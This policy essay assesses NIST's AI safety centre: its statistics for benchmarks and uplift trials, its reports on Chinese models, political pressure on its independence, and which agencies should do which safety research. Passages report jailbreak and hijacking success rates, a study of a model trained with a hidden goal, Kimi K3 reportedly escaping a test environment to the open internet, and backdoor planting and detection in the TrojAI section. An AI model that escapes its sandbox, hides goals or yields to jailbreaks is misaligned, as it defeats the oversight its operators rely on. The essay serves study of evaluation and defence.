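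They also propose using the generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other sciences. In its simplest form, it treats the log-odds of a correct answer as the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and estimates all abilities and difficulties together. NIST's staff tried it on the results of 22 frontier models on three well-known benchmarks. The estimated scores were similar to plain averages, and the intervals for the wider population were narrower. The method requires more assumptions about how difficulty varies, and an evaluator who gets them wrong will report too much confidence. NIST's staff acknowledge this and point out that the method provides some ways to check the assumptions.

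The estimates of difficulty are useful in their own right. They showed that questions labelled as hard in one benchmark were not reliably hard for the models. People and models may find different things difficult, or the labels may have been wrong to begin with. The method also showed different weaknesses on two reasoning tasks where a set of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about a table of penguins, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than others. On a task about formal fallacies, the difference between questions was smaller and the models' answers to the same question varied more.

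Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) takes this point much further. It objects that the draft treats the number of runs mostly as a way to trade cost against uncertainty, when repeated runs also show whether a system is reliable. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of tasks. The first always succeeds on the same 70 tasks in a hundred, so its operator can give the remaining 30 to a person. The second has a 70% chance on every task, so its operator can't tell which tasks to reassign, and the probability that it succeeds five times in a row on any given task is 0.7⁵, or 17%.

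To support the argument, the researchers ran 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability, by their measures, improved only marginally. Many agents coped well with software faults but failed when the instructions were reworded. The researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to have evaluators report the worst outcomes and their severity. They called their findings preliminary, and the models they tested are now old. Still, reporting severity seems right for safety work however newer models perform, because average accuracy gives a wrongly formatted date the same weight as a deleted database.

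The main argument against repeated testing is cost. Running each task five times in each of several wordings can multiply the computing bill by 15 or more, and a group of 15 to 20 people with ten days before a launch has to choose which tasks to repeat. A sensible compromise would be to run every task once and repeat those where failure would do serious harm.

Repeating an evaluation does not correct for a faulty answer key or grader. Many evaluators use another language model to grade answers, and the centre's staff listed how to validate such graders among their open questions for measurement science, according to NIST. Suppose a grader rejects 2% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. A model that truly scores 60% will appear to score about 63%, and one that truly scores 20% will appear to score nearly 28%. This grader makes weak models look better than they are, and asking more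 questions only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong score. The Princeton researchers found grading errors of this kind in a benchmark for customer service agents, which made agents look overconfident when they had been right.

### Failures too rare for a test

Testing before release reveals little about rare failures. If a model passes all 600 questions in a test, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/600, or one in 200. If it does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, the chance of seeing that in 600 test conversations is 0.6%. A product with ten million conversations a day would produce about a hundred such failures each day, so only monitoring after release will find them reliably.

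For NIST AI 800-4, the centre's staff used workshops with practitioners and a systematic review of published research to identify how organisations currently monitor deployed systems and what makes it difficult, according to NIST. The report is more a survey of the problem than a method. A method would have to specify, among other things, how to count failures that no user reports and how large a sample of conversations to read, and it would have to protect users' privacy. The centre could develop such a method but could not take the measurements itself, because developers hold the conversations and nothing public suggests that its agreements with them cover these records.

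### Measuring uplift in people

Researchers usually measure uplift directly with a randomised controlled trial, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare how many succeed. The group without the model normally keeps internet access, since a real attacker would have it too.

Such trials need many participants, especially where success is rare. Let p₁ be the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. For a trial with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the trial's "power"), the number of people in each group is about

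n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. For a rise from 10% to 20%, this gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, which is 196. A researcher therefore needs roughly 200 people in each group to detect that a model doubles the success rate. Smaller effects cost far more.

| Rise in success rate | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 90% power |
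|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | about 60 | about 80 |
| 10% to 20% | about 200 | about 260 |
| 5% to 10% | about 430 | about 580 |
| 10% to 15% | about 680 | about 910 |

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports one of the largest trials so far. In a real laboratory, 153 novices attempted a set of tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Four people with the models completed the core set (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. The group with the models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%).

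The trial is too small to show that the models of the time gave novices little help, though people have cited it as evidence of that. With about 77 people per group, it had only around a 40% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%. On a rough calculation, the interval for the difference that Hong and colleagues observed runs from 9 points worse with the models to 6 points better. The data are therefore consistent with a model that nearly doubled the success rate or one that had no effect. The trial does rule out a large effect fairly well, such as a model that let a quarter of novices finish. It also casts doubt on any simple reading of benchmarks, because the same generation of models scored very well on written biology tests.

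Most trials are designed to show that an effect exists, but a developer that wants to release a model safely needs to show that uplift is below some limit. If novices succeed 10% of the time with or without a model, showing that the model adds less than five percentage points takes about 445 people per group. At $5,000 per person for pay, supplies and supervision, a trial with 890 people would cost about $4.5 million, close to half of the centre's yearly budget. Even the trial with 400 people would cost a fifth of the budget.

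Researchers can use fewer participants, but the results will be somewhat less valid. One way is to score partial progress as well as complete success. If the model raises a progress score by 0.4 standard deviations, about 100 people per group are enough. But a person who completes four steps out of five has not made anything dangerous, and the last step may be the one where a model helps least. Researchers can also have each participant do some tasks with a model and some without, though what people learn in the first half of the experiment can affect their results in the second.

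Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, organised the possible errors with a scheme from social science that distinguishes four kinds of validity. Applied to uplift, they are roughly these:

- **Statistical conclusion validity:** the trial is large enough, and the analysis sound enough, to tell a real difference from luck.
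- **Internal validity:** the model caused the difference. A participant in the control group who secretly uses a chatbot at home makes uplift look smaller than it is.
- **Construct validity:** the tasks stand for the danger. Growing harmless cells is a reasonable stand-in for some steps in making a pathogen and a poor one for acquiring it.
- **External validity:** the result carries over to other people and models. Students who lose interest after six weeks may be a poor guide to a determined attacker.

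Kelly and colleagues added a fifth principle, that others should be able to inspect and repeat a trial. This is difficult when the company withdraws the model before the results appear. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies and found problems at every stage. Practitioners are developing solutions, including fixed versions of evaluation software and shared libraries of standard tasks, so that a later team can use the same set-up.

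If five universities each ran a trial with 40 people per group, each trial would be too small to detect a doubling from 10% to 20%. If all five used the same tasks, model and scoring rules, an analyst could combine them into one trial with 200 people per group. The centre would need to write the protocol, keep the tasks and persuade the universities to use them, but it would not have to pay for all five trials. A measurement laboratory is well suited to this work, and NIST already does something similar for search researchers.

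The centre's draft guide, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), could be the start of such a protocol. The centre is still collecting comments on it, and its usefulness will depend largely on how specific the final version is. Evaluators would gain most from a stated minimum effect that a study must be able to detect, rules on what the control group may use, and a requirement to publish the confidence interval for the difference between groups whether or not it is statistically significant. Without that last requirement, a developer could truthfully announce that a trial with 20 people per group found no significant uplift, even though a trial that small could miss a substantial effect.

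### Where measurement stops

Much of the research that safety experts want aims to make models easier to understand or harder to attack. The centre can measure progress on both, although it cannot make that progress itself.

Interpretability research tries to work out from a model's internal workings why it behaves as it does. Researchers can test its methods by planting something in a model for them to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams, which had the model's weights and training data, succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The centre could turn this into a yearly contest, with new hidden goals each time and a public score for each method. The results would interest its staff because one of their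 open questions is when a model's hidden activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, give a more reliable measurement than its answers do. But if no existing method can find a subtle hidden goal in a frontier model, the contest will keep showing the same failure until somebody invents a better method.

Robustness, the ability to withstand attacks and unusual conditions, is similar. In November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft on adversarial machine learning, SP 2400-102, which classifies attacks on AI agents by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and describes ways to reduce the damage. Common terms allow two laboratories to check that they are testing the same attack. A test can then show that one defence breaks after a hundred attempts and another after ten thousand. It doesn't show how to build a stronger defence, but a detailed record of which attacks succeeded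 can help the people who try.

NIST's older tests had the same division of labour. BM25, a formula for ranking documents that search engines still use, came from a team at City University in London that took part in TREC. The gains in face recognition came largely from deep neural networks, which researchers had developed elsewhere for other purposes. Both fields already had dozens of funded groups with their own reasons to work on the problem, and NIST gave them a shared test to work toward. Far fewer groups work on interpretability or on the control of AI agents, so a shared test there would guide the work of fewer groups, and the centre's grant budget would fund two or three more.

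## Publishing results and staying independent

A measurement laboratory needs outsiders to trust its results, because most people who rely on a measurement can't repeat it. The teams that entered NIST's search and face recognition tests accepted their scores even when they did badly. If they hadn't, nobody would have changed a program because of a NIST result.

People trust NIST's measurements partly because it publishes its methods, so competent outsiders can repeat a measurement or find a flaw in it. Its scientists also submit technical papers to an editorial board of colleagues, who catch many ordinary mistakes. Neither practice helps much if the laboratory wants a particular answer. Buyers trust the vitamin E figure on NIST's jar of peanut butter partly because NIST gains nothing from a higher or lower one.

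NIST's independence is harder to maintain inside the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. In 1953 the laboratory, then called the National Bureau of Standards, found that the battery additive AD-X2 was useless. The manufacturer complained, and the Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, demanded the resignation of the bureau's director, Allen Astin. Scientists protested until Weeks let Astin stay, and a National Academy of Sciences committee later reviewed and endorsed the bureau's tests. The bureau would have found it much harder to defend a result it had given the Secretary in private.

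The department is now in a similar position with AI. It wants American AI companies to win customers abroad, and it employs the people who score those companies' models and their rivals' models.

### Six reports on Chinese models

The centre has published six evaluations of individual models on NIST's website since it became CAISI in June 2025, all of them on open-weight models from Chinese companies.

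| Published | Model | Subjects covered |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Capabilities, cost, security, censorship, adoption |
| 12 December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | Capabilities, censorship, adoption |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capabilities, cost |
| 17 July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Capabilities, security, safeguards |
| 23 July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (with the British institute) | Cyber capabilities |
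| 17 September 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Cyber capabilities |

For its September 2025 report, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow an attacker's instructions.

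Secretary Lutnick announced these results by saying "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The centre's scores only partly support this. In a table CAISI published that December, DeepSeek V3.1 did far worse than GPT-5 on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges (40% against 73.5%), but scored within a point of it on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. It also beat gpt-oss, the only one of the four American models with downloadable weights, on six of the eight tests. That comparison would matter most to a company that wants to run a model on its own computers.

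The December table also fits poorly with the centre's description of Kimi K2 Thinking as "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics, where Kimi gained most. It scored 50.5% against 36.7% on one of the two cyber tests (the models tied on the other) and 84.3% against 77.6% on a mathematics contest. Such contests have few problems, so luck may explain some of the mathematics gain, but a neutral writer could easily have described the results more favourably. Readers can compare the description with the results only because the centre published the scores.

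In the same report, the centre found that Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% when they were in English. Testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

CAISI took more precautions with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It combined the results of nine benchmarks into one rating per model, on a scale like the one used for chess players. GPT-5.5 got 1,260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 999, V4 got 800 and GPT-5.4 mini got 749. A 400-point gap means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4's odds and would succeed about 93% of the time on a task where V4 had an even chance.

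CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own selection of tests put it about two months behind. Three tests explain most of the disagreement:

- a set of difficult hacking challenges, on which V4 scored 32% and GPT-5.5 71%;
- ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning (46% and 79%);
- PortBench, the centre's private test of translating software from one programming language to another (44% and 78%).

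On the other six tests, V4 came within seven points of GPT-5.5. Because CAISI weighted its five subjects equally, the remaining three tests make up half the total, so the "eight months" figure depends a good deal on the choice of weights. The centre has promised to describe PortBench in more detail.

Britain's institute, UK AISI, provides a check that is only partly independent, because it also tests models jointly with the centre. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models. That is a smaller gap, but it covers only cyber tasks.

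CAISI also reported that V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven tests. The centre published this result even though it was awkward for its department, which had advertised the opposite about DeepSeek seven months earlier.

The GLM-5.2 results were mixed too. CAISI (2026) rated the model about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in cyber capability about level with the four-month-old Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 helped with developing cyberattacks and refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models, but it seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI's full 21-page assessment includes appendices on the benchmarks, test set-up and statistics, so an outsider could repeat much of the work.

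The Kimi K3 report came out a week after the model did, which left little time for review. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, in which a model must turn flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 never ran code of its own choice on the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On a simulated corporate network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The testers noted that the network had no defenders and that K3's hosting arrangements had limited which tests they could run.

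These reports include American models for comparison. The centre last published a report devoted to an American model in late 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. One reason is that the centre needs nobody's permission to test a model it can download. Another is that, according to CAISI, the AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. CAISI described its task for American systems as assessing them, without mentioning publication. Most of the centre's evaluations remain unpublished.

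The statutes don't stop the centre from buying ordinary access to an American model already on sale and publishing a report on it. The comparisons already come close to this.

The imbalance has commercial effects. The Anthropic article *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cited the centre's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. It added its own result that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed on Anthropic's model, Claude. The safeguard result may well be right, since the centre has found weak safeguards in other Chinese models. But Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, competes with Anthropic and has no recent government report on Claude to cite in response.

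### Changes at the top

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director and lost the job four days later. A Commerce Department spokesman praised the "scientific leadership" of Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, in a statement to The Daily Signal (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Fall resigned in July, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has been acting director since.

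The usual explanation for Burns's removal is the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Transformer reported that the White House intervened partly for that reason. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote more cautiously to Lutnick that "many believe" this. The timing fits, but neither account is first-hand. There was also a legitimate reason for hesitation, since Burns would have overseen tests of his recent employer's models and its competitors'. Agencies usually handle such conflicts by temporarily recusing the official from particular decisions.

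Accounts of Fall's departure differ, even within Khanna's letter. Khanna wrote that Fall had resigned but later asked why the White House had "ousted" both men.

As head of NIST, Raman is also an Under Secretary of Commerce, as the organisation chart in NIST's budget submission confirms, and by law the Secretary exercises NIST's functions through him. So the centre had no legal independence to lose in 2026. A Secretary who dislikes a report can probably tell the Director not to publish it, unless a statute requires publication. The department's scientific integrity rules discourage officials from altering findings, but the Secretary oversees the department that enforces them. The centre's staff have mostly had to rely on custom and on the embarrassment that open interference would cause.

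### Whether the reports stopped

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out Trump's executive order of 2 June. Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, identified one of the officials as Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The centre was to keep evaluating models internally. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

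Much of the later coverage goes back to that article. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, cited it on 26 June when he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". Khanna cited it in August when he asked Lutnick why officials had blocked the reports. Both letters are public, but they show what members of Congress asked and don't independently confirm the order.

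The centre's list of publications on NIST's website shows that it did not stop publishing completely. The GLM-5.2 report appeared five weeks after the Journal's article, the Kimi K3 report six days after that, and the GLM-5.3 report in September. The centre published five model reports in fiscal 2026, the year of the reported pause, one more than NIST plans for fiscal 2027 without extra money.

ABC News was therefore too sweeping in November when it carried the Associated Press's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". By early December, the centre had published no model report since the one on GLM-5.3. Its later publications, on handling incidents and measuring uplift, are guidance and don't assess a particular model. But 11 weeks without a model report is not unusual. The centre also went 11 weeks without one between May and July, and 20 weeks between December and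 May.

Officials most likely either lifted the pause within weeks or never applied it to Chinese models that anyone can download. A pause on reports about American models would not be visible on the website, because the centre hadn't published such a report since 2024. If its staff had one ready in June, it has not been made public.

The centre has legitimate reasons to withhold some results. A report on a model's hacking ability could help criminals, and Trump's June order classified the government's cyber benchmarking. Budd accepted this, so he asked for publication only where possible. These reasons don't apply to tests of whether a Chinese model repeats party propaganda, and Khanna objected in particular that the centre had stopped publishing the results of such tests.

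The documents support Khanna on that point, but they don't suggest that the June order was the cause. The censorship results were already missing from the DeepSeek V4 report of 1 May, a month before the order. The Action Plan calls for such evaluations only "as appropriate", so the centre had some discretion. The administration had wanted these results and could only gain from publishing them, so a staff shortage is at least as likely an explanation as interference. Khanna also raised the news that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment in August and reached the open internet. The July report would not have predicted that, since the testers measured how well K3 attacked systems when told to.

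Two smaller changes also affect openness. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website on the testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation, Transformer reported. And NIST will follow new government-wide guidance on grants that forbids spending federal money on publishing research unless a statute requires it or an agency approves it beforehand. The guidance matters little for reports the centre posts on its own website, but it could make it harder for the universities it funds to publish in peer-reviewed journals that charge authors.

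### Closer to the White House

Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, which would be around the time Burns was briefly director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

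All of these sources are anonymous, but those in the White House, those in the Commerce Department and those who have left government agree on the direction of the change. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. Informal reporting does not change the statutes, under which the Secretary remains responsible for NIST's work.

Critics told the AP that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The evidence for muting is fairly good. Cairncross, whom the Journal named as one of the officials behind the pause, would now supervise some of the centre's leaders. His office also declined in November to hand over key documents on the government's testing framework, despite a September agreement with the group that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI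 Testing Framework*. There is no public evidence that anybody has changed a number. Officials who wanted to protect American companies could do so without changing any, by keeping the centre writing about Chinese models.

Others think the centre will gain influence, which it needs, and perhaps money. It apparently had little say in June, when the government forced Anthropic's models off the market. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders should be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions. An evaluator at those discussions might have been able to tell officials whether the jailbreak that alarmed them was serious.

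The argument about money is weaker. The White House had asked Congress for more money before the October plan became public, and neither chamber has set a figure for the centre in its draft budget. The move would also reduce testing. Three people would be 15 to 20% of a group of 15 to 20, and senior staff who spend their days in White House meetings will run fewer tests.

A testing body can be close to politicians and still publish its results. Britain's AI Security Institute has political backing and publishes regularly, though it is under less pressure than a US agency would be because most of the companies whose models it tests are American.

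Both predictions about the centre could come true. Its staff could have more influence on government decisions and tell the public less, much as intelligence analysts do. Officials might then make better decisions about particular models, but hospitals, foreign governments and other laboratories would gain little because they can't check unpublished results. Guidance on how to test models seems the most likely to keep being published, because officials have less reason to fear it. Reports on American models are the most at risk, and the centre could meet its target of four reports in fiscal 2027 without writing any about them.

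## Which safety research belongs with mission agencies

The centre's main advantage is that it can publish measurements that other people can check. Much safety research depends on other things, such as secrets, legal force or tens of millions of dollars. Five questions help to decide who should do a piece of work:

- Does it need legal compulsion?
- Does it need classified knowledge or hazardous facilities?
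- Does it need large payments to outside teams?
- Does it need years of speculative invention?
- Is its main value a neutral, public and repeatable result?

Answering yes to the question about public results favours giving the work to the centre, while answering yes to any of the others favours giving it to another organisation, usually a mission agency.

### Why these questions matter

A project that would fail if a company refused to take part needs an agency that can compel the company. NIST can order people to hand over evidence only after a building failure, and most mission agencies can't force an AI company to do anything either. DARPA can only fund work, and the binding directives issued by the cybersecurity agency, CISA, apply to civilian federal agencies, not companies. Moving such a project from the centre to a mission agency would therefore rarely help unless Congress first gave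 that agency the power to compel companies.

Anyone who grades a model's answer about a weapon has to know the right answer. If that answer is classified, the grader needs a security clearance, and the questions and probably the scores have to stay secret too. The centre's agreements allow tests in classified settings, but its task list on NIST's website gives it the lead only on "unclassified evaluations". Secret scores would also waste the centre's main advantage, which is that outsiders can check its results.

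The question about payments is partly about the centre's budget. In DARPA's newest AI safety programme, one university project can cost up to $1.5 million, and seven at that price would cost more than the centre receives in a year. Staff would also have to choose the teams, read their reports and drop the ones that fail, which in a group of 15 to 20 people would take time away from testing models.

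Invention takes longer than the centre can plan for. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, announced a programme on sabotaged AI models in February 2019 and published its final report in January 2026. Congress funds the centre one year at a time, and three people have led it since April. Even a well-funded, stable centre would have reason to leave invention to others, because a laboratory that builds its own defence competes with everyone whose defences it tests.

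A neutral public result matters most when the people relying on it don't trust each other. A hospital choosing between two AI products needs a test result that neither seller produced. A military commander mostly needs to know whether a system will work for his unit, and a private result serves him just as well.

The questions about secrecy and compulsion carry more weight because a larger appropriation can't remove those limits, but it could change the answers about payments and, to some extent, about long projects. It usually makes sense to split a project that needs both invention and a public result.

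### Applying the test

The answers in this table are judgements, and several could change with the details of a project.

| Kind of work | Compulsion? | Secrets or hazards? | Large payments? | Years of invention? | Public result the main value? | Best placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | No | No | No | No | Yes | The centre |
| Uplift trials | No | Rarely | Yes | No | Yes | National Institutes of Health to pay, the centre to write the protocol |
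| Tests of nuclear and other weapons knowledge | No | Yes | No | No | No | Energy Department laboratories |
| Tests of cyber capability | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | The NSA for the strongest closed models, the centre for open-weight ones |
| New interpretability methods | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | DARPA, with the NSF |
| New defences against adversarial inputs | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | DARPA |
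| Training models to follow human intentions | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | The NSF |
| Incident analysis | Often | Sometimes | No | No | Yes | CISA for cyberattacks, nobody for the rest |

Evaluation methods are easy to assign. The centre's current programme consists of guides on benchmarks, statistics and uplift, which cost little compared with the research that uses them.

The case for giving uplift trials to a mission agency is mixed. Their results are useful mainly because others can trust and repeat them, and trials with harmless tasks need no secret information, but a trial with a few hundred participants costs millions of dollars. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) would be a natural funder because it routinely funds randomised trials and already works with the centre on AI testing, but it has no public programme of this kind. Private money has paid for some of the work so far.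 The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a grant to the company Nemesys Insights for a benchmark and a human uplift study on industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations and factories. The Forum is an industry body, and the fund behind the grant has over $10 million from AI developers and philanthropists. The fund chose its grantees from more than 100 proposals, which suggests that money is scarcer than willing researchers.

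### Tests that depend on secrets

The Atomic Energy Act treats most information about nuclear weapon design as secret, whoever produces it. A chemist with a doctorate can check most of the 600 questions in Scale AI's DualChem test using published knowledge, but writing a proper answer key on warhead design requires a clearance. The Energy Department's laboratories are the obvious place to develop tests on warhead design, since they employ the people who design and maintain the weapons.

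Mission agencies have already shown how to get a useful result out of a classified subject. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It built the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons) and some of the national laboratories, using a list of warning signs that government experts could share with people outside the classified world. The classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests, which is encouraging, but those tests used a few hundred artificial conversations, which are a weak guide to real ones. If only one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, a classifier that wrongly flags even 1% of harmless ones will raise about 100 false alarms for each dangerous conversation.

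Research on cyber capability belongs partly with NIST and partly with mission agencies. Much of the knowledge is public, and the centre has published several hacking scores for Chinese models. But the NSA knows which weaknesses in foreign systems matter and which of them others have found, and it can't put that knowledge in a public test. Under the June 2026 order, the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to need early government access. No results from its tests are public.

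The order left NIST's part unclear. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that in August the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do in evaluating models, and that the framework covers proprietary models but not open ones. If that is right, the centre can fill the gap by evaluating open-weight models without asking another agency, as it did in its September report on GLM-5.3's cyber abilities. Excluding open models makes some sense because officials can't negotiate early access to a file that anyone can download, but the exclusion becomes harder to defend as open models catch up.

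### Research that depends on invention

The AI Action Plan directed DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness with the centre and the NSF, which became AI Forge. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university teams, reports that the programme's organisers met eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies in January 2026 to agree on the problems. The guide contains 15 challenges, five for each subject, and DARPA plans to revise it every six months.

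The interpretability challenges start from a weakness in current methods. Many can show that a feature inside a model was correlated with a decision but not that it caused the decision, so they don't help much in predicting what the model will do under stress. DARPA wants methods that identify the cause, and others that reconstruct why an agent took a series of actions. The guide also warns against automated explanations that read well but don't match what the model did.

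AI Forge's work on defences against adversarial inputs succeeds DARPA's earlier programme on deceptive inputs, but the problems have become harder. A very small number of manipulated training files can plant a hidden weakness. The guide describes a full check of internet-scale data as probably impossible, so it calls for training methods that limit the damage instead. It also calls for defences against AI attackers that can probe a target thousands of times a second. DARPA's related CLARA programme combines machine learning with rule-based reasoning to make AI more dependable. It pays teams as they reach milestones such as demonstrations and reports, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*.

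AI Forge uses "control" more broadly than safety researchers do, to include training models to follow human intentions. DARPA distinguishes two ways this training can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the reward doesn't capture what developers wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns something that works in training but fails badly in a new situation. DARPA wants models that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask a person when the stakes are high.

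The NSF is probably a better long-term home for this research than DARPA, because nobody yet knows which approach will work and the NSF can fund a project without naming the operator who will use the results. It also has some experience, having announced $10.9 million in 2023 for the first awards from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme it ran with private philanthropies.

AI Forge is small so far. A university may submit one abstract of up to five pages on one challenge, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, which runs the programme's platform. A governing council chooses which teams will present their ideas, and then picks the winners. Each project lasts 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the council. A letter from DARPA's programme manager, Matthew Marge, reproduced in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, described projects worth $750,000 to $3 million or more,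 but the first cycle had a cap of $1.5 million, excluding computing, which the programme provides separately.

In August 2026 the AI Forge website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. AI Forge is therefore good evidence of what the agencies want to fund, but it doesn't yet show that they will get it. Twelve months is also short for basic research, and a team that needs three years will have to win a new competition each year or find another sponsor.

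Three of the 15 challenges are measurement problems. The first is judging AI systems that do science better than human experts. The second is designing tests whose results predict how an agent will behave in use, even if the agent has learned to recognise a test. The third is developing common measures of resistance to attack that are credible enough to support certification decisions. Under the five questions, the centre would do most of this work, or at least test what the universities produce.

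### TrojAI, where IARPA paid and NIST tested

IARPA's programme on sabotaged models, Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), split the work in this way before the centre existed. A trojan, or backdoor, is set off by an input called the trigger. The programme's web page, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians in pictures but classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The model passes ordinary tests because the test pictures don't contain the patch. An agency that buys a finished model usually can't see the training data, so it needs a way to examine the model itself.

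IARPA paid four lead contractors to invent detectors: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. NIST led the main testing effort, with help from Sandia National Laboratories and two university-based research institutes. As Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe it, the work went in rounds:

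1. NIST trained a batch of models and planted trojans in about half of them.
2. It published some of the models for the teams to practise on and withheld the others.
3. Each team packed its detector into a software container, a single file with everything the program needs to run, and sent it to NIST.
4. NIST ran the detector on the hidden models in a virtual machine cut off from the internet.
5. It put the scores on a public leaderboard, which outside researchers could also enter, and prepared a harder round.

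NIST kept the hidden models from the teams, although sharing them would have avoided a lot of software trouble, because a skilled researcher could have found the trojans by hand and IARPA wanted a tool that works without such a person. Over the programme, the testers trained 19,264 models in 27 data sets, from tiny networks to language models with up to nine billion parameters. They ran the contest on one machine with six graphics processors, later replaced by four newer ones. The centre could afford similar equipment today.

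Two kinds of detector did best. Some teams looked for statistical oddities in a model's weights. This is fast because it doesn't require running the model, but it worked much less well on large models. Others used trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. Trigger inversion takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially in the later rounds with bigger models.

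The failures are at least as useful to a buyer. Methods that worked on image models often failed on language models until their inventors reworked them. Nobody found a way to remove a trojan and be sure it was gone. Some models also had "natural" trojans, weaknesses that nobody had planted. For instance, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize a cow. Reese and colleagues concluded that traditional detection methods were obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

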